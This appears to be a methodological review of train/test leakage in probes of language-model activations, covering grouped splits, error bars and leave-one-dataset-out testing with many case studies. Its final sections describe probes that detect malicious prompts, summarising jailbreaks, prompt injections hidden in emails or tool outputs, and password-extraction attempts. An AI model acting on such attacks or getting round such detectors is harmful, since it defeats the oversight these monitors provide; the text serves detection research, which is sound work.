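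Lévy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used TF-IDF for this purpose in *Brain-to-Text Decoding*. They recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed Spanish sentences, and trained a neural network to predict the keys from the recordings. Different volunteers typed the same sentences, and some sentences differed only by an added phrase. With a random split of the recordings, the network could have memorised a sentence from one person and reproduced it for another. The researchers therefore grouped the distinct sentences into clusters, with a similarity threshold of 0.5, and assigned whole clusters to training, validation and test sets in the ratio 80/10/10. The protocol had 128 distinct sentences, so a 10% test set contains only about 13 of them, even though the volunteers in one of the two recording set-ups typed about 5,000 sentences in total.

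Their clustering tool, scikit-learn's AgglomerativeClustering, starts with each text as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. With "single" linkage, the distance between two clusters is the distance between their closest members, so any two prompts above the similarity threshold end up in the same cluster. A split needs this guarantee, and the resulting clusters are exactly the connected components described above. "Average" linkage uses the mean distance between the clusters' members, so it can separate two near-identical prompts if the other members of their clusters are dissimilar.

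Lavertu and colleagues show what an imperfect search for similar items can miss, in an experiment structured like a probing study. They ran 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, short chains of amino acids that act against microbes, through a protein language model whose weights stayed fixed. They then used each peptide's averaged activations (960 numbers) to predict how strongly it acts against the bacterium *E. coli*, with both a linear predictor and a small neural network. They compared a random split with two grouped splits, both meant to keep peptides that share more than 50% of their sequence on the same side. One grouped split used MMseqs2, a program that clusters sequences quickly by skipping some comparisons, and the other used their own program, Refnd.

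| Split | Linear predictor | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2 clusters | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The scores are correlations between predicted and measured strength, averaged over ten splits. After the MMseqs2 split, a substantial share of test peptides still had a training peptide above the 50% threshold. Refnd left few such peptides, and the scores fell further. Lavertu and colleagues used the same number of training peptides for all three splits, so a smaller training set does not explain the drop.

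The leak helped the neural network more than the linear predictor. The network led by 0.065 under the random split and by 0.022 with MMseqs2 clusters, and it fell slightly behind with Refnd. A researcher comparing linear and nonlinear probes under a random split could see a similar lead and conclude that the language model encodes the property nonlinearly, when the nonlinear probe is only better at using sibling prompts. Part of the network's lead on the peptide data may still be real, because in one random split it also scored higher (0.498 to 0.448) on the 231 test peptides without a close relative in training.

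That last comparison is a useful check for any probe dataset. After making the split, the researcher finds each test prompt's most similar training prompt and plots the similarities. A cluster of values near 1 means the search missed some siblings. The researcher can also compute accuracy separately for test prompts with close and distant neighbours. In the peptide data, the network's correlation was 0.729 for test peptides with a training neighbour of at least 80% identity, compared with 0.498 for those with only distant neighbours.

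Lavertu and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold to match the conditions of use. The researcher collects examples like those the model will process in practice, measures how far each is from its nearest training example, and picks the threshold that gives the test set about the same distribution of distances. A strict threshold makes the test harder than the real task if the probe will mostly screen close variations on known requests, while a loose one makes it too easy if the requests will be unfamiliar.

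### Fitting and checking each fold

Once the groups are fixed, every step fitted to data has to use only the training rows. Scaling subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both of which should be computed on those rows. Principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces activations to the directions in which they vary most, should also be fitted only to them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues followed this rule for their second dataset, which they scaled using values computed on the first.

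In Python, a pipeline handles this automatically. In the code below, X holds the activations, y the labels and *component* the group numbers. The variables *pair*, *scenario* and *template* hold the recorded keys, and *near_duplicate* holds the results of the similarity search.

```python
folds = StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=0)
for train, test in folds.split(X, y, groups=component):
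    for key in (pair, scenario, template, near_duplicate):
        assert not set(key[train]) & set(key[test])
    probe = make_pipeline(StandardScaler(), PCA(50), LogisticRegression())
    probe.fit(X[train], y[train])
    predictions[test] = probe.predict(X[test])
```

The "assert" line stops the program if any key has rows on both sides. It checks the original keys, not the component numbers, so it also catches mistakes in the linking step. Printing the number of groups and the share of positive rows in each fold will reveal most other faults.

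Choosing the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights, requires a further split. The researcher divides the training rows again to compare several penalties, and this inner split must keep the same groups together. The default inner folds in scikit-learn ignore groups. Random inner folds would favour penalties weak enough for the probe to memorise scenarios, much as the random split favoured the neural network in the peptide experiment. This would not inflate the outer score, but the probe would be worse than it could have been. The same reasoning applies to choosing a layer, a larger problem covered in its own section below.

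Fixing the folds before seeing any results also helps, because a researcher who tries several random seeds can be tempted to keep the one with the best result. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, committed the folds, the prompts and the scoring script before training any models.

### When everything links into one component

Linking rows by several keys can join the whole dataset into one component, which leaves nothing to split. The vignettes in the social-attribution study, for example, have eight scenario types and three kinds of relation: general interactions, blame for another person's act, and chains of command. A researcher might want to hold out relations as well as types, because the study fixes some factors by role and a probe could learn those roles. But the company setting occurs with all three relations, so linking by both type and relation joins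 all 4,776 questions.

One solution is to run a separate evaluation for each key. Eight folds by type would test the probe on new settings, and three folds by relation would test it on new relations. Neither evaluation would test the probe on prompts where both are new.

To test both at once, the researcher can hold out one combination and discard every training question that shares either key with it. Testing on the 252 questions about a chain of command in a company means discarding the other 1,007 company questions and the other 495 chain-of-command questions. That leaves 3,022 questions for training, about two thirds of those outside the test set. Repeating this for each of the 11 templates puts every question in the test set once.

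When the links come from text similarity, there may be no such combinations to hold out. Refnd can then divide a large component into communities, which are groups of rows with many links among themselves and few to other groups, and assign each community to one side of the split. It can also remove any training rows that are still linked to a test row. Lavertu and colleagues expect this to remove few rows, since communities have few outside links. In their own experiment, however, the three sets together averaged about 8,870 of the 11,059 peptides, which implies a loss of about a fifth.

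Grouping prompts by textual similarity sometimes fails. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also wrote 4,588 investment prompts, which they used for experiments other than the probes described above. These prompts share nearly all their text and differ in the sums of money, the delays and the deadline, so any measure of textual similarity would group them together. Their recorded settings are a better basis for splitting them. A researcher could, for example, hold out some of the 17 deadline settings.

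If no reasonable choice of keys gives more than a few groups, the dataset has too little variety to support the claim. A probe trained and tested on one scenario may work well there, but finding out whether it works on others requires testing it on new scenarios.

### Error bars for grouped rows

Grouping rows removes the leak, but the test rows still depend on each other. If a probe misclassifies one request to backdate an invoice, it will probably misclassify the other four too.

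The design effect measures how much evidence this dependence costs. Let m be the number of rows per scenario and ρ the correlation between two rows of the same scenario, where each row counts as 1 if the probe classifies it correctly and 0 if not. The variance of the accuracy is larger than it would be for independent rows by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by this factor. For example, a test set of 20 scenarios with 5 rows each and a correlation of 0.5 has a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so its 100 rows count as about 33 independent ones. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/33.3) = 0.087, compared with √(0.25/100) = 0.050 if all 100 rows were independent.

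The larger standard error can change a conclusion. An accuracy of 65% is three standard errors above chance if the rows are independent, which is strong evidence. With the larger one, it is only 1.7 standard errors above chance, which could easily be luck if the researcher has tried several layers.

Writing more paraphrases of each scenario barely increases the effective sample size. With 50 rows per scenario instead of 5, the 20 scenarios would supply 1,000 rows, but the effective sample size would rise only from 33 to 39. It cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, which is 40 here. Doubling the number of scenarios, with 5 rows each, would raise the effective sample size to 67.

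The correlation can also be negative, for example when a probe with no signal is tested on opposite-label pairs. If the probe classified exactly one row of each pair correctly, ρ would be −1, the design effect would be 0, and accuracy would always be 50%. Error bars that treat the rows as independent would then be too wide.

If all scenarios have the same number of rows, the researcher does not need to estimate ρ. They can compute the accuracy for each scenario, take the standard deviation of these accuracies and divide it by the square root of the number of scenarios. In the example, this again gives 0.087.

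Kasneci and Kasneci held out whole misconceptions but computed their error bars from individual dialogues. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they report that the tutor gave in to one kind of pressure in 17.9% of dialogues, plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. That margin would be right for 756 independent dialogues, but these dialogues come from 252 misconceptions, each presented at three levels of confidence. They report that failures cluster in a small number of misconceptions, which suggests that results for the same misconception are positively correlated. If that correlation were 0.5, the design effect would be 2 and the margin would be about 3.9 points.

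The social-attribution study computes confidence intervals for the language models' scores by resampling whole scenarios. For its experiments on changing activations, it instead uses a binomial test that treats questions as independent, and acknowledges that the p-values ignore the dependence between questions about the same scenario. It counts a result as positive if p is below 0.01. If the design effect were 2, correcting for it would raise a p-value just below 0.01 to about 0.05.

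A bootstrap over scenarios works for groups of any size and for measures such as AUROC. From the 20 test scenarios, the researcher draws 20 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recomputes the score using all rows of each drawn scenario. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval. To compare two probes, the researcher scores both on the same drawn scenarios in each repetition and records the difference. The method is less reliable with few groups. Eight scenario types, for example, give a poor estimate of how much types vary. The trained probes also stay fixed, so the interval leaves out the variation that other training scenarios would cause.

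Rane tested whether a classifier could identify the domain a language model was fine-tuned on, such as medicine or code, and computed intervals over both rows (models) and groups (datasets). Rane fine-tuned a small model twice on each of 18 datasets, which gave 36 models, and always tested the classifier on datasets it had not been trained on. With five domains, chance is 20%. A classifier that used statistics of the changed weights was right 41.7% of the time. Resampling the 36 models gave an interval from 25.0% to 58.3%, which excludes chance, but resampling the 18 datasets gave a wider interval, from 19.4% to 63.9%, which includes it. Rane concludes that this result alone does not establish the effect. Classifiers that used activations or generated text scored 61.1% and 63.9%, and both kinds of interval excluded chance for each.

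Rane later added a third model for each dataset, which increased the number of models by half without adding a dataset. This narrowed the interval over models by 22% but the interval over datasets by only 8%, leaving the lower end of the dataset interval at 20.3%, barely above chance. The extra models helped about as little as extra paraphrases would in a probe dataset.

A permutation test gives a p-value instead of an interval. The researcher shuffles the labels by whole scenario, as in the leakage check described earlier, then trains and tests the probe with the same procedure. Repeating this many times gives the range of accuracies that occur when the labels have no relation to the activations. The p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1), where N is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one. Shuffling individual rows would break up the scenarios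 and make the chance scores vary too little, so ordinary results would look significant. For opposite-label pairs, the researcher again swaps labels at random within pairs instead of shuffling.

The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained ten probes with shuffled labels at each layer. That is enough to show that the accuracy of shuffled-label probes stays near 50%, but ten shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. The number of scenarios also limits the p-value. Eight scenarios, four of them positive, allow only 70 assignments of labels, so even a perfect score can't give a p-value below about 0.014. Twenty scenarios, ten of them positive, allow 184,756 assignments.

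## Random and grouped splits compared on the same data

When researchers re-evaluate the same data with related rows kept on the same side of the train/test split, some results barely change, while in others the main finding disappears. The additive model predicts the largest changes when the property is only weakly represented in the activations and most test rows in the random split have related rows in training.

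Switching from a random split to a grouped split removes paraphrases of the test prompts from the training set, but it also reduces the number of scenarios the probe trains on. In the set of 500 prompts, a random row split trains the probe on about 100 scenarios with four paraphrases each, while a grouped split trains it on 80 scenarios with five each. Both training sets have 400 rows, but the probe trained on fewer scenarios may score lower even if the random split leaked nothing. A researcher can separate the two effects with a single probe by holding out 20 whole scenarios and one paraphrase from each of the other 80, training on the remaining 320 rows, and testing on each held-out set. Apart from chance differences between scenarios, the gap between the two scores comes only from having paraphrases of the test prompts in the training set.

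### Repeated words

The oldest such comparisons concern words. Early probes often predicted a word's part of speech from a translation model's vector for it. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so the occurrences of a word are siblings with the same label. Bisazza and Tump (2018) found in *The Lazy Encoder* that a probe could predict even a random feature of words with high accuracy if the same words occurred in the training and test data. The translation model can't have encoded a feature that researchers assigned at random, so the probe must have recognised the words. Bisazza and Tump therefore divided the vocabulary at random, trained on words from one part and tested on words from the other.

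In *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, Rosa and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy this recognition adds. They randomly divided the training sentences into two halves and trained the probe on the first half only. On the test sentences, they compared the probe's accuracy on words that occurred only in the first half with its accuracy on words that occurred only in the second. The random split keeps word frequency from skewing the comparison, as it would if they simply compared familiar words, which are mostly common, with unfamiliar ones, which are mostly rare. Both scores come from the same probe, so the amount and variety of its training data can't explain the gap.

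They applied the method to a model that translates Czech into English. Its static embeddings assign each word one vector regardless of context. With 50 training sentences, a linear probe on these embeddings identified the part of speech of 98.5% of the seen words and 74.3% of the unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the figures were 93.5% and 88.0%. For the model's output states, which also depend on the rest of the sentence, the gap between seen and unseen words was 3.3 points with 50 sentences and disappeared with 30,000.

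Both patterns fit the additive model. A word has the same static embedding every time it occurs, so a test word that was seen in training matches its training occurrences exactly. In an output state, the rest of the sentence adds noise to that match. More training sentences bring in more words, which become harder to tell apart as their number grows, as people did in the simulation by Saeb and colleagues.

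Rosa and colleagues conclude that memorisation is worse with a stronger classifier, but their figures support this only for the output states, where a small neural network had a larger gap than the linear probe at every training size. For static embeddings, the linear probe had the larger gap at every size because the network did better on unseen words. Using a linear probe therefore doesn't remove the need for a grouped split.

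The method provides little evidence about common words because nearly all the words it compares are rare. If a word occurs in ten training sentences, the chance that all ten fall in the first half is only about 1 in 1,000.

### Variants of one word

A language model's unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation and that token's row. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, trained probes on these rows to find out when in the model's training the rows begin to reflect word meanings. These probes use weights instead of activations, but related examples can leak between the training and test sets in the same way.

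The labels came from WordNet, a database that sorts words into broad categories such as nouns for animals. For each of 35 categories, a logistic regression classified tokens in the vocabulary as members or non-members. Many words have several token variants, such as "Dog" and "dog" with a space in front, which belong to the same category. Under a random split, 1,199 of the 3,249 category members in the test sets (37%) had a variant in the training set.

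Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the train/test split lowered the final median balanced accuracy from 0.874 to 0.841 in Pythia-160M, a small open model. It fell by about 0.04 with four other random seeds, and the median for the larger Pythia-1B fell by 0.060. Balanced accuracy gives members and non-members of a category equal weight, so if the loss affects only members, a fall of 0.04 means that the probe's miss rate on them rises by about 8 percentage points. Since only 37% of members had a variant in the training set, those variants would have raised the probe's success on these tokens by roughly 20 percentage points.

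The category *noun.relation* has 24 tokens, which come from only 14 words. Under the random split it counted as decodable, meaning its probe reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.55 at three successive checkpoints. Under the grouped split its balanced accuracy stayed at 0.500 throughout training, which is what a probe scores if it gives every token the same label. He et al. conclude that the accuracy under the random split came from having variants of the same word on both sides of the split. The test is small, since a third of 24 tokens is only eight.

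The paper's main claim, which is about timing, held under the grouped split, where 34 of the 35 categories still became decodable within the first 1,000 training steps. At steps 256 and 512, the median difference between the two splits was at most 0.005. This is probably because the rows for "dog" and "Dog" start out as unrelated random numbers, so at first they share no component that could leak. As training gradually makes them more alike, the leak grows.

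The study's control categories were unlikely to expose this leak. One control replaced each category with random tokens of similar frequency and length. These rarely include several variants of one word, so the probe has few chances to use one variant to classify another. A better control would draw random words and include all the variants of each.

### Neighbouring positions in a text

Activations from neighbouring positions in a long text are also siblings, because they share nearly all of the preceding text. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared splits for such data in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They generated sequences of letters with hidden Markov models, which move at random between states that an observer can't see and emit a letter at each move. An observer can best predict the next letter by tracking the belief state, the probability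 of each hidden state given the letters so far.

The researchers gave six language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. They then used linear regression as a probe to predict the belief state from the activation at each position. They scored each probe by R², the share of the variation in the belief state that the probe explains. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average. At the best layer, R² was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of process and language model.

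These scores come from the last 5,000 positions of each sequence, with a random 1,000 used for training and the other 4,000 for testing. With this split, 36% of test positions are next to a training position, and 89% are within five letters of one.

Balcells and colleagues therefore also tried two stricter splits, one that keeps neighbouring positions together and one that tests the probe on a different sequence. Most results changed little. The exception was a family of processes called Arch at high values of its parameter α, where R² fell from 0.88 under the random split to 0.64 under one stricter split and 0.74 under the other. The splits agree at lower values of α, so the random split had also hidden how much harder Arch's belief states are to read when α is high.

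R² should fall further when the belief state changes slowly from one letter to the next, because a probe can then do well by recognising a test position's neighbours and predicting something close to their belief states. Arch fits this explanation if a high α makes its belief states change slowly. A researcher could test the explanation by computing the correlation between neighbouring belief states for all 40 processes and comparing it with the fall in R².

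One of the study's controls randomly reassigned the belief states among positions, and R² became extremely low. Like shuffling labels row by row, this doesn't rule out leakage, because neighbouring positions no longer have similar belief states after the shuffle. A better control would pair each activation with the belief state from several hundred positions later, which would keep neighbouring belief states similar while removing most of their connection to the activations.

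### A probe that scored the same under both splits

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* generated 500 multi-step arithmetic problems and gave each one to five language models twice, once with a correct answer to an earlier step in the text and once with an incorrect one. Probes trained to detect the incorrect answers had an AUROC above 0.98 for all five models under ordinary cross-validation folds. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 for any model.

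The additive model predicts this result. The two versions of a problem have opposite labels, so a leak would have lowered the score, but a strong signal outweighs the leak. Five folds leave at least 800 rows for training. With that many rows, the property direction d needs to be only about one twenty-eighth as long as the scenario component to outweigh the leak in a difference-of-means probe.

At layer 0, before the model has processed any context, a probe using only the last token had an AUROC of 0.500 for every model. The last token's activation at this layer depends only on which token it is. If all the prompts end with the same token, their activations are identical, so there is no scenario component to leak. This would explain why the AUROC was not far below 0.500, as expected under a random row split for pairs with opposite labels and no signal.

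The grouped result shows that the probe didn't depend on recognising individual problems, but it doesn't show the same for templates. The researchers state that their training and test data share no template, but all 500 problems come from twelve template functions that fill in different numbers. With about 40 problems per function, the same functions must supply both the training and test data. Testing whether the probe depends on templates would require a split into twelve groups, one per function. The researchers' test on unseen types of error, described earlier, was harder for the probe. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91, but that could still be a much larger fall than 0.003.

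Brain decoding has a similar problem when researchers hold out people but not sentences. Several volunteers often read, hear or type the same sentences, so a decoder tested on a new person may have trained on brain recordings of other people for every test sentence. Lévy and colleagues grouped their typing data by sentence to avoid this. In the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between picking a sentence from a list of candidates, transcribing it exactly and recovering its meaning. They argue that these tasks need different tests even though all three produce text. A good score on new people and old sentences shows that a decoder can pick out a known sentence, but not that it can transcribe a new one.

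### Kirin's corrections

Kirin corrected earlier scores in two papers on looped language models, which run their layers several times for each token. In both papers, other things changed along with the split.

In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, the split may not explain all of the changes described earlier, from 84.5% to 61.5% for the probe on differences and from 21.75% to 54.9% for the probe on single replies. The amount of data also changed, from 1,000 examples in the first version of the paper to 40,000 pairs in the current one.

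The second version shows how another error can distort such a comparison. Kirin had already split the data by pair and reported 56.5% for the probe on differences, which made it look as if leakage had added 28 points. But the software had cut off the ends of long conversations, and the two replies in a pair differ only at the end, so 615 of the 8,000 test pairs became identical inputs. Another 34 pairs already had identical texts, and Kirin's scoring rule counted all 649 as errors. Keeping the ends of the conversations and giving ties half credit raised the score to 60.6%. The final figure of 61.5% uses activations from only the last of the model's four passes through its layers, as the original 84.5% did.

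The paper's original title, *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States*, referred to the claim that the model stores preference as a comparison. In the first version, that claim rested on a 63-point gap between two probes. When both probes rank the same pairs under the corrected split, the gap is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.7. Kirin adds that linear probes could not have settled the question under any split. A linear probe's score for the difference between two replies equals its score for one reply minus its score for the other, so the two probes can express the same rankings and differ only in how Kirin trained them.

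The same paper also corrects an error that a split by pair would not have fixed, because it came from position bias rather than leakage between siblings. A larger classifier had scored 95.2%, but Kirin had always tested it with the preferred reply first, and the classifier favoured whichever reply came first. When Kirin scored every pair in both orders, the classifier's accuracy was 64.7%.

Kirin's other paper includes a probe that ranks candidate answers from five domains, such as maths and coding. The probe's score is the share of questions for which its top-ranked answer is among the best answers. An earlier version of the paper reported a score of 0.669 on a split in which 195 item IDs appeared in both the training and test sets, and the current version reports 0.627 without those items.

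Leakage probably did not cause this fall. The IDs came from row numbers, which repeat across the files for different maths subjects, so two items with the same ID were probably different questions. If so, training on one would have helped the probe little with the other.

The 195 items are also too few to explain the difference, if each ID stands for one question. Even if all of them had been in the old test set and the probe had ranked every one correctly, adding them back to the current 3,525 questions would raise the score only from 0.627 to 0.647. Kirin also changed how ties count, but this lowered comparable scores by less than 0.01. The rest of the difference must come from something else, such as a different choice of test questions.

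### Does the additive model predict which scores moved?

In the clear cases, the additive model correctly predicts whether siblings raise or lower scores. Siblings with the same label raised the scores for word categories. Siblings with opposite labels pushed Kirin's probe for single replies below chance, and they did the same in the NQ-Swap data.

It also explains much of the difference in size. The preference signal in Kirin's data is weak, so siblings could account for most of the score, while the arithmetic errors were so easy to detect that siblings made no difference. Before rerunning anything, a researcher has most reason to doubt a modest score that depends on siblings with the same label. One probe's few-point advantage over another also deserves more suspicion than the finding that both beat chance.

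None of these studies tests the model's quantitative predictions. Testing them would require the lengths of the scenario component, the property direction and the noise, all of which a researcher could estimate from the activations. For the 500 prompts, the team could also train on one, two, three or four paraphrases of each scenario and check whether the gap between familiar and new scenarios grows as predicted.

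Small differences between splits can also be noise, because results depend on which groups are assigned to which folds. In one test in Kirin, activations improved the prediction of whether an answer would be correct by about 0.05 in AUROC, compared with a baseline that used only the model's confidence and features of the question. scikit-learn's GroupKFold doesn't fix the order of groups of equal size, so Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 random orders. Across these 31 grouped splits, the improvement ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and its confidence interval excluded zero in only 16. Anyone who compares one random split with one grouped split should therefore repeat both with several seeds before interpreting a difference of about 0.01.

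No one appears to have systematically counted how many published probe accuracies come from random splits of related prompts, or measured how far those accuracies would fall under a grouped split. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey counted papers affected by leakage, but in other fields. The cases in this section can't be used to estimate either figure, because they come from researchers who thought to check. Large errors are also more likely to lead to a published correction, while a check that finds no serious problem may be reported only in an appendix, if at all.

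The table gives the scores for each comparison. For the word-level probes, the two scores are for seen and unseen words.

| Study and probe | Siblings | With siblings in training | Without | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa and colleagues, static embeddings, linear probe, 50 sentences | Same word | 98.5% | 74.3% | None; one probe gives both scores |
| Rosa and colleagues, output states, linear probe, 30,000 sentences | Same word | 95.8% | 95.9% | None; one probe gives both scores |
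| He and colleagues, median of 35 categories | Variants of a word | 0.874 balanced accuracy | 0.841 | Fewer distinct words in training |
| He and colleagues, *noun.relation* | Variants of a word | At least 0.55 at three checkpoints | 0.500 | Fewer distinct words in training |
| Balcells and colleagues, Arch at high α | Neighbouring positions | R² of 0.88 | 0.64 or 0.74 | Two different stricter splits |
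| *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, five models | Versions of a problem, opposite labels | AUROC above 0.98 | Within 0.003 | Layer chosen again within the grouped folds |
| *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, difference between replies | A difference and its negative | 84.5% | 61.5% | More data; possibly different shortening of texts |
| *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, single replies | Replies to one request, opposite labels | 21.75% | 54.9% | More data; possibly different shortening of texts |
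| Kirin, ranking of answers | Items with the same ID, probably unrelated | 0.669 | 0.627 | 195 items removed; new rule for ties |

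## Leave-one-domain-out and leave-one-dataset-out tests

Under a grouped split, the probe still trains on other scenarios from the test row's domain, which leave-one-domain-out removes. The difference matters most when the domain itself predicts the label. To describe that case, the additive model needs one more part, a component t_k that all rows of domain k share:

h = m + t_k + s_i + y·d + e

Suppose d is zero and there are ten equally large domains, five with only harmful requests and five with only harmless ones. Under a grouped split by scenario, the training data contain many other scenarios from each test row's domain, all with the same label as that row, so the probe can score close to 100% by recognising the domain. If the researcher holds out the whole domain, the probe has not seen that domain's component in training and cannot use it to predict the label.

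### The procedure and its origin

With K domains, the researcher trains K probes, each time fitting everything, including the scaling and the penalty on large weights, without the domain left out for testing. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, writes the result for dataset Dᵢ as

LODOᵢ = Metric(f_(D∖Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

where f_(D∖Dᵢ) is the probe trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and Metric is accuracy, AUROC or another score. The procedure gives K results, which researchers then average or pool.

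Leave-one-domain-out testing comes from research on domain generalisation, which studies how well a classifier trained on several domains works on one it has never seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven collections of images, each time hiding one domain for testing. It also describes leave-one-domain-out as a way to choose settings, such as penalty strength, without using the test domain. For each candidate setting, the researcher holds out each training domain in turn and averages the scores. The researcher then retrains on all the training domains with the best setting.

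Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this choice of settings assumes that training and test domains come from one "meta-distribution" over domains. Using an average LODO score to predict performance on a new domain requires the same assumption, that the new domain resembles a random draw from the population that supplied the others.

### Defining a domain

The domain to hold out depends on what will be new when the probe is in use. A company that expects new kinds of attack should hold out kinds of attack, while one that expects familiar attacks in a new product should hold out products. Researchers often treat each dataset as a domain because the boundaries already exist, but two datasets may contain much the same material.

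In the handwritten-digit dataset Rotated MNIST, for example, each domain is one angle of rotation. The usual version shows the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so a model tested on digits at 75° has trained on the same digits at 60°. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data, and they give each angle its own digits. A probe dataset would have the same problem if paraphrases of one scenario were spread over several domains. Sources that share prompts or templates therefore have to be merged into one domain before the test, just as rows with a shared key have to stay on one side of a split.

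Fomin merged Mosscap and Gandalf, two datasets of attempts to make a language model reveal a secret password, because both use the same system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes the user's message. If Fomin had held out Mosscap alone, that system prompt would have remained in the training data through the 114 Gandalf prompts, labeled "malicious".

A later paper, *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), seems to have missed a case of this kind. It holds out each of 29 datasets in turn, but its list of sources gives the same online repository for two of them, Code Exercise and Python Code Alpaca. If the list is right, holding out one leaves the other in the training data. All five probes classified at least 99% of each dataset correctly.

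### Fomin's test of probes for malicious prompts

Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful material; jailbreaks, which use role-play or other framing to get past a model's safety training; and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email, document or tool output that the model reads. Merging Mosscap and Gandalf leaves 17 datasets, of which six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign ones, and six contain both.

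Fomin recorded the activation at the end of the user's message in each prompt and fitted a logistic regression to these activations to classify prompts as malicious or benign. Five-fold cross-validation spread every dataset across all folds. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing held out one dataset at a time and pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets into a single AUROC.

| Model | AUROC, five-fold cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap in points |
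|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of misranked pairs rises from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22. (Fomin picked the layer for some of these models by their LODO scores, a practice that a later section covers.)

Six of the datasets come with an official test set. The Llama-3.1-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on those test sets, so official test data from datasets the probe had trained on was no harder than a random fold. The next table compares the probe's accuracy on each official test set with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

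| Dataset | Malicious share | Official test set | LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different prompts. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap of 2.5 points is within sampling error. The other gaps are too large to be sampling error, except perhaps SafeGuard's.

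Fomin also searched for near-duplicates across datasets and found that 10.5% were exact duplicates, all benign prompts that appear in more than one benign-only dataset. Fomin concludes that LODO eliminates this leak and that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap. The first claim looks wrong, because when LODO holds out one benign dataset, copies of its prompts remain in the others. The second is still plausible, because removing those copies could lower the LODO scores of the benign datasets.

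Training data can also resemble the held-out dataset without sharing any text with it. To measure the effect, Fomin held out whole categories of attack instead of single datasets. Accuracy fell by another 2.6 points overall, but almost all of the loss on attacks came from one category. For AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of plain harmful requests, accuracy was 71.1% when each was held out alone and 44.6% when both were held out together. The other sets of attacks evidently do little to prepare a probe for plain requests, so the LODO score for each of these two datasets depends on having the other in training. The lower figure is the better estimate of how the probe would handle a new category of attack.

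### What recognising the dataset is worth

Under cross-validation, a probe could succeed by learning which dataset a prompt comes from. Fomin tested whether this was possible by training another classifier to identify the dataset from the activations. It was right for 89.1% of prompts, compared with about 14% for always guessing the largest dataset.

Based on the sizes of the 17 datasets, a rule that labelled each prompt with the more common class in its source would be right about 90% of the time. Scoring each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its source would give an AUROC of about 0.97. The cross-validation AUROC of 0.996 is only slightly higher than this, even though the rule uses no information about the content of individual prompts. The LODO result of 0.912 is well below both.

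The classifier shows only that the probe could have used the dataset's identity. Fomin looked for more direct evidence by removing from the activations the 16 directions that best separate the datasets. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points for LLMail, a set of emails with hidden instructions, and fell by 34.4 points for InjecAgent, where the attack arrives in a tool's output. The directions that separate the datasets therefore also help separate malicious from benign prompts, so removing them loses some of the signal.

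Fomin tried seven remedies in all:

| Remedy | Change in LODO score, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the features so that a second network cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting rows by 1/(size of dataset) | −1.0 |
| Weighting rows by 1/√(size of dataset) | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes | 0.0 or −0.1 |
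| Deleting 22 dataset-dependent features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC. But LODO accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B was 81.8%, which left plenty of room for improvement. Fomin did not search the settings exhaustively, and the first remedy gave unstable results across random seeds. Still, the outcome agrees with earlier work on images, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best published results of methods designed for unseen domains.

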